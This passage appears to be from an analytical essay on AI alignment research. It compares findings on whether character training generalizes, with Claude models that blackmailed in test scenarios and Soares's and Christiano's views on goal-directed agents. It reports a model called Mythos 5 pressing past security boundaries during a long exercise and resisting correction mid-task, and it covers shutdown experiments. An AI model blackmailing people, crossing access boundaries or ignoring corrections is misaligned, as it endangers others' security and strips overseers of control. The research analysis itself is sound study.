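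Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior arose largely because Claude's training had taught it how to behave in chats but not as an agent with tools. On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. Two findings support this explanation. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if training had tied its good behavior to a particular character. And training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

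OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in closely related situations, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chats and agents, the choice of documents made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The two teams used different models and documents, so it is hard to say which difference explains the differing results.

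Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of training to find a few that generalized. The models in the incidents also came after Anthropic began using methods from that research. Good behavior in fictional dilemmas was evidently not enough to predict what a model would do twenty hours into an exercise it could not finish.

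A trained trait, good or bad, is a weak basis for prediction if it appears only in some contexts. If Claude is honest in conversations but not when it gets stuck on a task as an agent, a more accurate attribution than "Claude is honest" has to include the context.

### What long tasks have shown about wanting

Soares expected that an AI able to complete long tasks would keep returning to its target despite obstacles. Mythos 5 did roughly that for many hours. In the behaviorist sense, it wanted to finish the exercise, and it treated other people's security as another obstacle.

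These incidents do not support Soares's further claim that the target may be one nobody asked for. Anthropic traced all four to the task in the prompt. It searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, not for hidden goals, so the search is only weak evidence that such goals are absent.

Christiano expected people to be able to redirect an agent with a new instruction. The shutdown experiments and the effect of the operator's message on Opus 4.7 mostly support this. The reminder that lost much of its effect within three turns does not fit neatly with either view. Mythos 5 had no goal that outlasted its instructions, since it had been told to do the exercise, but after hours of work a correction did not change its behavior for long. Such an agent could be hard to stop in the middle of a job even if it fully obeys new instructions at the start of the next one.

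Better agents also may not have to be more stubborn. Everitt and colleagues found only a weak relation between how capable a model was and how fully it used its abilities, though they tested older models on short tasks. Mythos 5.1, the most capable model Anthropic compared, never tried to cross the boundary in the simulated jobs. It could still want to finish its work, in Soares's sense, while treating a boundary as a reason to stop.

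Anthropic came close to testing whether that kind of restraint makes an agent worse at its job. It prepared training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. If persistence and skill at long tasks are more or less the same thing, as Soares held, one would expect some loss of that sort. After further experiments, Anthropic decided that the exercises had not been particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving them out had been a mistake.
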